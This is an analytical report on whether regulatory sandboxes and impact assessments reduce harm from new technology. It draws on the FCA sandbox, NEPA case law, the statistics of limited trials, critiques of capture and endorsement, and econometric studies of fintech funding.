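# Do regulatory sandboxes and pre-deployment impact assessments reduce harm from new technology?

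## What sandboxes and impact assessments are and how they could prevent harm

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with tailored guidance and sometimes relief from rules. An impact assessment is a written study of the harms a project may cause and the measures against them, and it must be finished before the decision or launch. Governments use both for projects whose dangers are still hard to judge, from new forms of lending to software that decides welfare claims, and have recently begun to use them for AI.

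Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set the pattern for sandboxes, and its *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) gives a simple example. A firm offers its new investment advice software to a limited number of customers. Human advisers review the advice before any trade goes through, so a bad recommendation should not cost anyone money. The firm learns how people use the platform and how the algorithm compares with a human adviser.

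Seven counties in Utah wanted to build about 88 miles of railway. Before the US Surface Transportation Board could approve the line, it had to write an impact assessment, a report on how the line would affect the environment. Because the railway had not been built, every harm in the report was a prediction, whereas the customers in the FCA's example could lose real savings.

### Where the two tools came from

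Environmental impact assessment predates the regulatory sandbox by more than four decades. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Most countries now have a similar law. Privacy officials borrowed the method in the 1990s, and since 2018 EU law has required a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. In 2019, Canada's government applied the idea to algorithms, with a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they put an automated decision system into service.

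The word "sandbox" comes from computing, where it means a sealed-off environment in which programmers can run code without risk to other systems (Genicot, *From Blueprint to Reality*, 2024). The British government's science office recommended something similar for finance, the Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to study it, and the FCA published its plan in November 2015. The FCA took its first applications in June 2016, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

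Three of the four benefits the FCA listed for its sandbox were commercial: cheaper and faster launches, easier access to finance, and more products tested. The fourth was the chance to build consumer protection into a product before it reached a mass market. The supporting figures were commercial too, such as an estimate from other industries that regulatory uncertainty lengthens the time to market by about a third. A sandbox can therefore meet most of its founders' aims without preventing any harm, and much of the research on sandboxes measures those commercial aims.

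Other regulators copied the scheme quickly. The World Bank's *Four years and counting* lists 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries by 2020, more than half of them dating from 2018 and 2019. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) lists 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries. Of these, 90 involve AI, up from 31 in the group's count a year earlier. The 90 include schemes where AI is only one of several technologies, and the number of AI schemes that involve a regulator is probably nearer 60. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* lists 46 regulatory AI sandboxes, 15 "operational" ones for technical testing, and 13 that mix the two.

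### How a sandbox runs

Most steps in the FCA's procedure are also used elsewhere. A firm applies by describing its product and the test it wants to run. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff currently screen the application in two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials takes another 8 to 12 weeks to decide. A firm that fails the first screening cannot appeal. The product must be genuinely new and offer consumers a clear benefit. Under its *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, the FCA also favours firms that have already done some testing and have the resources for more. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to run a test.

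An accepted firm then agrees a test plan with a case officer. According to the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, the plan includes a timeline, measures of success, a risk assessment, safeguards, an exit strategy, and a limit on customers or transactions, called an exposure cap. The FCA wants the group of customers to be large enough to yield statistically useful data but small enough to contain the damage. Tests normally last about six months.

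Ordinary consumers keep their right to complain to the financial ombudsman and to claim from the national compensation scheme. The FCA negotiates further safeguards case by case, depending on the product. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or else lend 95% of its value, interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the houses did not sell. Another firm sent out automated investment advice at once but told customers not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it. This let the algorithm run exactly as it would after launch while customers stayed protected.

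During the test, the firm reports to its case officer as set out in the test plan. Every firm must also have an exit plan so that the test can stop at any point with little harm to participants. One firm used its exit plan in the first year, though this was because too few customers had signed up. At the end of the test, the firm writes a final report, which the FCA reviews.

The next step depends on the firm's legal status. A start-up usually tests under a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the test, and must apply to have the restrictions lifted before a full launch. That makes the sandbox a form of staged deployment, meaning release in steps with a decision at each one to go on, change or stop. A bank that already holds a full licence doesn't need this permission. In the FCA's original design, the regulator reads the bank's report, and then the bank decides whether to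 launch.

### Relief from rules, or only advice

Genicot notes that some sandboxes exist mainly to grant legal exemptions, while others are essentially a forum for discussion between regulator and developer. The FCA's sandbox falls between the two, offering both regulatory relief and guidance. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page says the scheme is "not regulatory exempt". As relief, the FCA can waive or modify its own rules for a test, but not national or international law. It can also write a letter promising no enforcement action, but the promise lasts only as long as the test and leaves the firm liable to its customers. Its guidance includes "informal steers", which firms follow at their own risk.

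Privacy regulators have less power to relax the law for sandbox participants. France's data protection authority says that its scheme is a sandbox but not a regulatory one, because the law does not let it lift any legal constraint, even temporarily. *Learning from Practice* (2025), by the data policy think tank CIPL, reports that the British privacy regulator writes comfort letters instead, and that full exemptions from the law are rare anywhere. The EU's AI Act, which requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, protects developers from administrative fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) points out that they still have to pay for damage to third parties.

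A sandbox's effect on harm depends on whether it waives rules or only gives advice. If a rule would have kept a product off the market, waiving it exposes people to a product they would otherwise have been protected from, so what the firm and the regulator learn has to prevent at least as much harm as the waiver causes. If the product was legal and would have launched anyway, advice can hardly make things worse, except by giving the firm credibility it has not earned. But advice without a live test gives the regulator nothing to observe.

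### How an impact assessment runs

The type of project usually determines whether an impact assessment is required. Under NEPA, federal agencies must write a full report for certain infrastructure projects that the government builds, funds or approves, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). EU privacy law uses a vaguer test, requiring an assessment when a plan is likely to pose a "high risk" to people's rights, and the organisation that wants to use the data first judges whether its own plan is risky.

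Assessors next describe the project, its purpose and, in environmental work, the alternatives to it. They also decide where the project ends, and any harm outside that boundary is left out of the risk analysis, however careful the analysts are. Opponents of the Utah railway argued that the Board should have counted pollution from the oil wells and refineries that the line would serve. The Supreme Court disagreed in May 2025, holding that an agency need not assess separate projects that the one under review might lead to.

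The analysts then estimate how likely and how serious each harm is and propose ways to reduce it, such as a different route, a shorter period for keeping data, or a person who checks refusals. Review comes next and varies widely. US agencies have traditionally published a draft, taken comments from other agencies and the public, and answered them in a final version alongside a record of the decision. An organisation doing a data protection impact assessment asks its own data protection officer for advice and has no general duty to publish the assessment. The last step is follow-up, which means checking whether the predictions came true and whether the promised measures exist. It is easy to skip because the project has its permission by then.

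Some impact assessments bind the people who decide, while others, such as those under NEPA, only inform them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". An agency can document that a project will do serious damage and still approve it. EU nature law is stricter about protected sites. The authority may agree to a project only once it is sure that the project will not harm the site, unless there is an overriding public interest and no alternative. Under privacy law, an organisation must consult the regulator if a high risk remains after mitigation, and the regulator can forbid the project. But the organisation itself reports whether a high risk remains, so it largely controls whether the regulator is consulted.

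Even an assessment that only informs a decision can stop a project if opponents sue. Opponents of American projects have long sued over gaps in the report to halt the project, often successfully, according to the National Law Review. The 2025 ruling makes this harder. Judges must now defer more to agencies, and a faulty report does not always invalidate the approval, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. Any protection that came from the fear of a lawsuit has presumably shrunk.

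### The chain from warning to fewer injuries

For either tool to reduce harm, roughly the following has to happen:

1. Somebody foresees a harm on paper or observes it in a test.
2. Somebody with the power to do so alters the product, adds a safeguard or abandons the launch. Call this a design change.
3. The regulator acts on what it has learned, with a new rule, fresh guidance, a refusal, a condition or enforcement. Call this regulator uptake.
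4. Fewer people come to harm than would have done otherwise.

A design change can protect one product's customers even if the regulator learns nothing. When the regulator applies what it learns to firms that never took part, their customers benefit too. Since a sandbox admits perhaps a few dozen firms a year, any large effect on the public would have to come mostly from the regulator applying those lessons to other firms.

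Each step needs different evidence. Researchers can check whether the tools detect harms by comparing an assessment's forecasts, or the problems found in a test, with what went wrong after launch. This requires records from years later, which often do not exist. The best evidence of design changes is a pair of dated plans, from before and after, with some indication of why they differ, because firms also change products for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, the FCA counts firms that reworked their business model after a test, but a firm may do that because customers found the price too high.

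When regulators use what they learn from a sandbox, there should be written evidence of it, and sometimes there is. Norway's data protection authority publishes a detailed report on every project in its sandbox, so anyone can check whether the same reasoning appears in later guidance. The FCA keeps firms' proposals confidential, which makes this much harder to check in Britain.

Harm is the most direct outcome to measure, but researchers measure it least often. They should measure it as a rate, such as complaints or losses per thousand customers, because a sandbox that caps exposure will produce few injuries simply by having few customers. The count should include people harmed during the test and people harmed because they trusted a product that a regulator had seemed to vouch for. The Datasphere Initiative reports that companies have begun to treat participation almost as a "badge of honor",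 and a bad product could do more damage with that status than without it.

### Why the comparison is hard to get

The fourth step is hard to test because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe the same firm launching the same product both with and without the scheme, so researchers look for similar firms outside it. The FCA's admission criteria make such firms very hard to find.

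Comparing firms admitted to a sandbox with firms that were rejected can make a useless sandbox look effective. Suppose 100 firms apply. Half are careful and harm 2 customers in every thousand, and the other half are careless and harm 10. The regulator admits 40 careful firms and 10 careless ones. Even if the sandbox has no effect, the admitted firms will harm 3.6 customers per thousand and the rejected firms 8.4, so the sandbox will seem to have cut harm by more than half. This is a selection effect, a difference that existed before the sandbox began but looks like its result. Customers can also select themselves. The FCA warned in 2015 that if firms test only on people who have given informed consent, cautious people will stay away, which will distort the results.

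Supervision creates a bias in the opposite direction. A sandbox firm with a case officer and a duty to report will record problems that a rival outside the sandbox never notices, and may look more dangerous for that reason alone.

The effect of impact assessments is hard to measure for a different reason. The law usually requires one for every project of a certain kind, so the projects without one are mostly smaller or less harmful and don't make a fair comparison. Some of the effect may also come before an assessment begins, when a developer drops a plan that would look bad in the report or scales it down to fall below the legal threshold. These cases may be the clearest examples of assessments preventing harm, or of developers evading them, but hardly any leave a record.

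A lottery would solve much of this for sandboxes. A regulator with more eligible applicants than places could draw lots and track the firms it turned away as closely as those it admitted. It would have to justify the draw to the rejected firms, and with only a few dozen firms in a round, the comparison would detect only a very large effect. Comparing groups is easier within a single firm's test. In the FCA's first year, one large bank offered an automatic savings tool to some customers, who saved significantly more than a control group of similar customers. That result is evidence about the tool, but the FCA would have needed a control group of banks to learn whether the sandbox itself did any good.

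## Theory: what a limited trial can reveal and what it misses

Most arguments for a limited trial are about timing. A new product is cheap to change, but nobody yet knows what is wrong with it. By the time its faults are obvious, customers and suppliers depend on it and changing it is expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A small trial reveals some of the faults while the firm can still fix them cheaply. If the product does serious harm, the trial also limits that harm to a few thousand people, whom the firm can perhaps afford to compensate.

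Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt a new technology, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and found that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, pointed out that if people learn about harms by using the technology, faster adoption is usually better because it reveals problems sooner. A small trial is a compromise in which some people use the product while the rest wait, but it can reveal a harm only if the harm is common enough to appear in a small group.

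### How often a first stage catches the problem

Suppose a product harms each user with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of the n users in a trial is harmed is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one million people would eventually use a product. The regulator first lets the firm offer it to 5,000 of them and cancels the launch if even one is harmed.

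| True rate of harm | Chance that the first stage reveals it | Expected harms if everyone gets it at once | Expected harms with the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | 1,000 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 100 | 61 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 10 | 9.5 |

In the top row, about 5 people are harmed during the trial itself. There is also a 0.7% chance that nobody is harmed and the launch goes ahead, which adds about 7 more harms on average. In the bottom row, the trial will probably harm nobody and the product will go on sale, so on average the trial prevents about 0.5 of 10 harms. Few people will mind if the harm is a lost refund, but if it is a death, the trial has done very little to stop what people most wanted it to prevent.

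If the firm must also pass a second stage of 50,000 users, expected harms fall from 61 to about 4 when the risk of harm is 1 in 10,000 (the middle row). When the risk is 1 in 100,000, they fall only from 9.5 to about 6.

The same arithmetic shows how little a trial proves when no harm occurs in it. If none of n users is harmed, the highest reasonably plausible rate of harm is the rate p at which a trial of that size would have a 5% chance of showing none. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. For 5,000 users without a harm, the upper limit is 6 in 10,000, or 600 people in a market of a million. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 users,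 too many for a limited trial. The same calculation applies to tests of AI systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100, with the same 5% chance of error, takes 299 harm-free trials, which existing benchmarks can supply. A harm ten times rarer would take about ten times as many.

An upper limit is also a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, warns that using the limit as a cautious estimate in later decisions can backfire. A regulator who expected 600 victims after every clean trial of 5,000 would ban many harmless products. The paper recommends combining the trial result with what is already known, such as the record of similar products.

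Cancelling a launch after one harm makes sense only if existing products cause almost none. Suppose the ordinary product harms 1 customer in 1,000 and the new one harms 2 in 1,000. In a trial with 5,000 customers, the ordinary product would harm 5 on average and the new one 10. A regulator that stops the launch at 10 cases would wrongly stop a product no worse than the ordinary one about 3% of the time, and would let the worse one through about 46% of the time. So a trial that is very good at detecting a new kind of harm may often miss an increase in a familiar one.

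Firms can use the defects a trial finds to estimate how likely users are to meet ones it missed. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses an old statistical method, which divides the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 500 reports include 10 defects that only one person met, the chance that the next user meets a new defect is at most about 2%. The estimate is too high on average, but in one of the paper's simulations, with only 25 reports, it was too low in almost half the runs. The firm also has to record every encounter, because a list with one entry per defect would make each seem to have been met only once. Testers who decide as they go when to stop need a stricter rule, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*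 (2026) gives one for AI.

### Why a clean trial breeds confidence

A firm that wants to launch will read too much into a trial that finds no harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models this problem. A firm develops a technology step by step and privately learns whether it is dangerous. Given the same beliefs, the firm always wants to develop the technology further than the regulator does. The regulator does not know what the firm might learn or how fast, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

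The best rule looks much like a sandbox with a hard limit. The firm pays a fixed fee at the start, can then develop freely up to a cap, and must stop there whatever it has found. Below the cap, the regulator can rely on the firm's own caution, because the firm is keener to continue than the regulator, and if it wants to quit, the regulator would want that too. The cap is needed because the firm may also want to continue when the regulator would have stopped. Where harms are rare and extreme, like a market crash, each month without one makes the firm slightly more optimistic, and just confident enough to continue. Without a hard cap, the regulator's losses in the model have no limit.

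Koh and Sanguanmoo also conclude that the cap should move only when the regulator's own view changes, which is a demanding condition. If a regulator widens a test because the firm reports that all is well, the firm is in effect making the decision. The model assumes that development is irreversible, so the case for a hard cap is weaker for a product that the firm can withdraw quickly.

### Harms that never reach the count

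The table's figures hold only if the regulator hears about every harm. If only one harmed customer in ten complains, because the rest don't notice, blame themselves or don't bother, a product that harms 1 user in 1,000 looks like one that harms 1 in 10,000. The first stage then catches it 39% of the time, and expected harms fall from 1,000 to about 608, rather than to 12. The complaint counts from Utah's trial of new legal services may understate harm for the same reason.

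Slow harms have the same effect. If a bad pension product hurts people evenly over five years, only a tenth of the damage will occur during a six-month test, and a harm that starts in the second year will not appear at all. Waiting longer helps with this, but adding customers does not. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh 2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting, and finds that a cap on how fast the technology may grow, adjusted as the regulator learns, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. In practice, that might mean pausing between stages even when nothing has gone wrong.

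The FCA's worry that cautious people will stay out of a test also matters here. Suppose a harm affects only vulnerable customers, who make up 1 in 20 of the eventual users, and reaches 1 in 50 of them. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but if only 1 in 100 of the trial's customers is vulnerable, the chance of catching the problem drops from over 99% to about 64%. Harms may also not be independent across customers, since a single software fault may hit every customer on the same day or none of them. Independence is an even weaker assumption for AI agents, whose behaviour can change with the task.

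A trial can also harm people who never signed up for it. Capping the number of customers in a driverless car trial does not limit the number of pedestrians exposed to the cars. Crampes and Estache (2023), in *Efficiency vs. equity concerns in regulatory sandboxes*, raise a related problem with tests in energy markets. In 2021, Britain's energy regulator let two electricity distributors try a new way of pricing connections for on-street car chargers in Cambridge, Norwich and Redbridge. Such a test can show whether more people buy electric cars. But if dirty generators supply the extra power, the firms may gain while society loses, and counting cars would not reveal this. Crampes and Estache want regulators to model who gains and who loses before the test starts, so that they know what to measure. In their simplest model, the regulator should refuse the test if the calculations already show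 that society would be worse off.

### Capture, endorsement and unfair advantage

Critics of sandboxes doubt that the regulator is the honest observer assumed so far. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a law professor's review of the first decade, argues that a regulator running a sandbox becomes a "cheerleader" for the firms in it, because it chose them and is partly answerable for their success. It also hears about the technology mainly from the people who sell it, and if it has few engineers, it will tend to adopt the sellers' view of the risks. Such a regulator may be slow to stop a test or to pass bad news to other regulators who supervise rival firms.

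The firms in a sandbox also don't represent the market. Allen notes that a regulator learns nothing there about firms that built their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. The second group could easily be the most dangerous, and its firms are unlikely to be in a sandbox.

Allen's main complaint is that relief removes protection. The firm helps write the replacement safeguards, and it is likely to ignore or misunderstand the harms in its own business model. The relief may also outlast the test. According to research by Douglas Sarro that she cites, crypto trading platforms in Canadian sandboxes still could not comply with securities law when their terms ended. Regulators let the exemptions stand rather than shut down businesses that by then had customers and staff. This is a serious problem for the staged model, because stopping gets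 politically harder with every stage.

In *The Sandbox Paradox*, Knight and Mitchell (2019) take a free-market perspective and worry that sandboxes harm the firms left outside. Firms will apply only if admission benefits them, and that benefit puts their competitors at a disadvantage. A firm with a test licence can gain customers while its rival is still paying for a full one. Investors and consumers may also take admission as a sign that the regulator has vetted the firm and approves of it. Admission is worth more when fewer firms get in, so those already inside have a reason to lobby for strict limits on entry.

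Sandboxes could be unfair to competitors and still make products safer. But unfairness to competitors and harm to the public coincide when customers read admission to a sandbox as approval of the product. A trial of 5,000 people with no complaints will then reassure customers further, even though the product could still harm 600 of every million users.

### Replies, and what they cost

Regulators can address much of this through design. They can waive only a licence requirement, for example, and keep the rules on fraud and disclosure. They can also keep firms liable, as the FCA's sandbox does. Australia's financial regulator requires firms that test without a licence to have adequate resources to compensate customers, which matters because a bankrupt start-up cannot pay damages. Compensation works less well for harms that money cannot repair.

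A regulator can also give advice without granting any regulatory relief. Allen cites a 2019 report by a UN special advocate and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which found that regulators could settle most questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test, and more cheaply through an advice office. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the cost of running a sandbox. An advice office seems sufficient for questions about what the law means, but not for the question in the table.

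To reduce unfair advantage, Knight and Mitchell suggest admitting firms liberally, giving weight to whether a competitor has already had a place, and publishing the legal reasoning behind each decision so that outsiders can use it. They also describe Australia's licensing exemption, which any firm that meets published conditions can use without the regulator selecting it. That removes most of the favouritism and probably some of the endorsement, but presumably also much of the close supervision.

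Sandboxes that keep legal protections in place are less attractive to firms. The EU's AI sandboxes cannot relax legal rules, and taking part does not create a presumption that a product complies with the AI Act. Ahern (2025) names both as concerns for firms deciding whether to apply. Such sandboxes may therefore have few participants to learn from, and a regulator under pressure to fill places will be tempted to offer more legal relief.

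### Foresight or paperwork

An impact assessment can cover harms that are too rare, too slow or too widely spread for any trial to catch. For example, an engineer does not need to watch 300,000 dams to know that a dam can burst. But an assessment can only cover harms that somebody thinks of.

The optimistic theory of impact assessments is that writing one makes a project's promoters think about harms they would otherwise overlook. Promoters naturally focus on purpose, cost and schedule. Having to describe the harms forces them to find out who lives downstream or who will see the data, and to set out alternatives they would otherwise have skipped. They may have to hire a biologist or a privacy lawyer, who can then object while the plans are still in draft. Developers who expect neighbours and judges to read the published assessment also have a reason to remove the worst features first. If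 this is right, most of the benefit comes before a project is approved, and a law that never blocks a project could still make projects safer.

The pessimistic theory is that whoever writes an impact assessment usually wants the project to go ahead, and so has a reason to understate its risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that developers who disagree with the regulator about how far to go have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully, and a self-assessment is such a report. Suppose that admitting a high risk would cost a company €200,000 in delay and advice, and that regulators catch 1 false assessment in 100. On money alone, the fine would have to exceed €20 million to make honesty worthwhile. This overstates the problem, because companies also fear scandal and have staff who care. But it suggests that whether anybody reads the assessments matters more than the size of the fine.

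Impact assessments can miss harms even when the people writing them are honest. An assessment that starts after the contracts are signed can only describe a fixed design. Standard forms encourage generic answers, and fear of lawsuits makes reports longer without making the dangers easier to find. As Allen points out, technology firms often know little about the fields they want to disrupt, so they can't list harms they have never heard of. If nobody follows up, assessors never learn that their forecasts were wrong.

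Impact assessments may produce foresight or just paperwork. Both theories are plausible, and each may be true of different offices in the same government. If assessments produce foresight, the records should include early drafts, dated design changes, and occasionally an abandoned project. If they produce just paperwork, the documents should arrive late and resemble one another, and assessors should nearly always judge the remaining risk acceptable.

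## Statistical studies of fintech sandboxes

Economists who study financial sandboxes have mostly measured their effect on funding. Commercial databases record how much a start-up raises from investors and when, so researchers can do this without the regulator's help. Data on customers' losses are much harder to get. Allen reviewed ten years of evidence and found studies of funding and patents, but none of whether the new products benefited anyone besides the firms. The funding studies are still relevant to harm because they are the most careful attempts to separate a sandbox's effect on a firm from differences that existed before the firm entered.

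### Funding after admission

The best-known study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), found that fintech firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by about 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

The FCA admitted firms in batches, the first five between November 2016 and April 2019, so the economists could compare a firm that entered in 2016 with one that would enter in 2018. Suppose entrants go from raising £100,000 a quarter to £150,000, while the waiting firms go from £100,000 to £130,000. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, £20,000 a quarter. This method removes the effect of anything that lifts all fintech firms at once, such as a boom in venture capital. It also removes the crudest selection effect, because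 every firm in the comparison was good enough to win a place eventually.

An earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), covers 56 of the 118 firms that the FCA had accepted. These 56 had usable records in PitchBook, a database of investment deals, and were small enough to count as start-ups. Earlier and later entrants had similar funding trends before entry, and a firm's age did not predict which batch it joined. The economists also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintech firms that never entered but resembled them in age, industry, location, business stage and the sex of the chief executive, and again found a gain of about 15%.

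The two headline figures, a 15% rise in the amount raised and a 50% rise in the chance of raising money, are hard to reconcile. In a column for VoxEU, the economists put the chance of raising money in any quarter at 6.1% on average and 9.2% after entry. If firms raised money 50% more often and their deals stayed the same size, they would raise about 50% more in total. Either the deals shrank by about a quarter, or the 15% is partly a result of how it was calculated. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so in the 2020 version the economists added 1 to every amount before taking logs. This makes the percentage depend on the unit. A firm that goes from nothing to $1 million gains 0.69 on this scale if the amounts are in millions, and 13.8 if they are in dollars. The 50% figure doesn't have this problem and is probably more reliable.

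### What the investors were responding to

Cornelli and colleagues found that the gain went almost entirely to young and small firms. An established company can show investors its accounts, customers and regulatory record, but investors in a two-year-old start-up have to guess whether the product works and whether the law allows it. If admission answers some of those questions, it should help young and small firms most. The number of first-time investors per deal rose by about 30%, and American investors took a larger share. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer's advice less.

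Publicity could produce some of the same pattern. Cornelli and colleagues concede in a footnote that news coverage might help obscure firms more than famous ones. They also could not rule out that admission works as a "stamp of approval", and the timing of the gains suggests that it does. The gains were largest in the first two quarters after entry and had faded after about two years. When the economists left out the first year after entry, the remaining gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

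Much of the extra money therefore arrived while the six-month tests were still running, so those investors were reacting to the FCA's decision to admit the firm, not to the results. The FCA made that decision before anybody knew how the product would treat its customers. The consultancy Deloitte found in interviews that admission gave firms more credibility with customers as well as investors, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). This gives some support to the fear that customers read a place in the sandbox as a safety check.

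### Better firms, or firms made better?

Comparing early entrants with later ones does not remove every selection effect. Firms choose when to apply, and a firm is likely to apply when its product is nearly ready, which is also when it would look for funding. The FCA adds to this effect by favouring firms that have already done some testing. A start-up might well have raised the same sum at the same time without the sandbox. Similar trends before entry are evidence against gradual differences between firms, but they do not rule out this effect, because a product can become ready suddenly.

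Firms waiting to enter the sandbox may also delay fundraising until the FCA announces their place, because they expect the announcement to raise their value. That would depress funding in the comparison group and make the sandbox look better than it is. The regression in the 2020 version partly compares new entrants with firms that entered earlier, so it would also overstate the benefit if the earlier firms' gains were already fading. Neither problem is likely to be large, because the comparison with matched firms that never entered avoids both and gave nearly the same result. But the matching could not account for the quality of a firm's idea or its managers, which the FCA tries to judge.

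Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan tried to separate the sandbox's selection of good firms from its effect on them. They paired each sandbox start-up with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms were bigger, with an average of 22 employees against 11, and raised money in 17% of quarters against 13%. But they did not raise money more often after entry, and the raw share of quarters with a deal fell from 19.6% to 16.2%. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox did more to pick good firms than to speed them up. When they compared only sandbox firms with one another, as Cornelli and colleagues did, they still found no significant gain in funding, though there were weak signs that firms hired more staff.

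This result is compatible with the gain of 3 percentage points that Cornelli and colleagues found. The fundraising comparison rests on 38 pairs of firms, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way on the change after entry. Cornelli and colleagues also measured each firm against its own past, whereas Hellmann and colleagues compared firms within an industry. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that a different treatment of age and location may explain part of the gap. On present evidence, admitted firms were clearly stronger to begin with, and admission probably helped some of the youngest raise money sooner.

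The selection result matters more than the funding result for judging whether sandboxes reduce harm, because selection bias can make a useless sandbox look safe. The FCA's favourable review of its own sandbox's first year had no comparison group.

### Effects on everybody else

Hellmann and colleagues also studied firms that never entered the sandbox, and found the clearest benefit there. They counted new high-growth start-ups in 23 industries in each quarter from 2015 to 2020. Each additional sandbox firm in an industry was followed by about 9% more start-ups there two quarters later, and about 4% more companies raising money a year later. Neither figure rose in the year before the sandbox firm entered, so the sandbox was probably not just following a boom. The evidence is patchy, though, because three of the ten estimates covering the quarter of entry and the four after it were significant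 at the 10% level or better, and chance alone would produce about one.

The likely mechanism is imitation. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in Britain, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms knew that the regulator would probably accept the same arrangement. This is a form of regulator uptake, and it reaches far more people than the test did. Whether it protects them depends on whether a quiz stops people from making investments they can't afford, which none of these studies tested. The later platforms also had no case officer, exposure cap or exit plan.

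If the spillovers are real, they also undermine Cornelli and colleagues' study of funding, which assumed that one firm's admission does not affect another's fundraising. If admission helps rivals raise money too, the comparison group has received part of the benefit, and the measured gap is smaller than the true effect.

Studies of whole countries could in principle capture such wider effects. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared nine places that had adopted a sandbox, including Britain, Singapore and Australia, with nine that had not, including the United States, Germany and China. It used data on 3,296 venture investments made up to July 2018. After adoption, total fintech investment rose by 37.7% on average and the average size of an investment by 86.4%. Both increases were larger than in the comparison countries. The number of investments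 did not rise significantly, and it probably fell, since average size grew more than the total. If sandboxes helped unknown firms get their first investment, we would expect the number to rise. The pattern looks more like a maturing market, in which investors put larger sums into fewer companies.

A sample of eighteen countries cannot settle much. Goo and Heo controlled for two indices of financial development and innovation, but acknowledge that other factors may have played a part. They also dated some sandboxes from the announcement, before any firm could have tested anything. Governments don't adopt sandboxes at random. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) finds sandboxes in only 11 of 30 European jurisdictions, and treats adoption as a choice among policy instruments rather than a measure of how friendly a country is to innovation. A government that opens a sandbox may also be cutting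 taxes for start-ups or trying to attract foreign banks.

American states make a better comparison, since they share a currency and a federal government. Tran, in *Banks, Fintech Disruptions, and Labor Consequences*, a poster for the American Finance Association's 2023 meeting, used the fact that ten states passed sandbox laws at different times. The number of fintech start-ups rose by about 8% in those states relative to the others, a result significant only at the 10% level. Tran also found that bank wages rose by about 15% and bank employment by more than 11%. These increases seem too large for a few extra start-ups to have caused, which suggests that the adopting states were growing faster for other reasons. The main attraction of an American sandbox is that a firm can start without a state licence, which can cost over $1 million and take two years. Licensed firms also have to submit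 to regular examinations and, in some states, post a bond. If the 8% rise is right, it is a reason to worry about harm, because the laws may have drawn in firms that those checks would have held up.

The studies from Asia measure outcomes even less directly related to consumer harm. *Fintech Pilot Programs and Digital Innovation* (Yu and Cho, 2025) examined China's fintech pilot zones using 26,746 annual observations of listed companies between 2009 and 2023. Companies in a pilot zone used about 0.8 more digital terms per thousand words of their annual reports. However, the programmes cover whole areas, whereas sandboxes involve tests by selected firms, and a company can write about blockchain without using it. *Lessons from Financial Regulatory Sandbox on Financial Services Industry* found that 36 South Korean start-ups raised on average more than twice as much after entering the sandbox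 as before. This is weak evidence that the sandbox helped, because the study had no comparison group and start-ups that survive tend to raise larger sums in each round.

### Why funding and survival cannot stand in for safety

None of these studies measured complaints, customers' losses, mis-selling, refunds or the cost of firms that collapsed with customers' money. In 2020, Cornelli and colleagues thought it too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability, and warned that their results do not prove that sandboxes make society better off.

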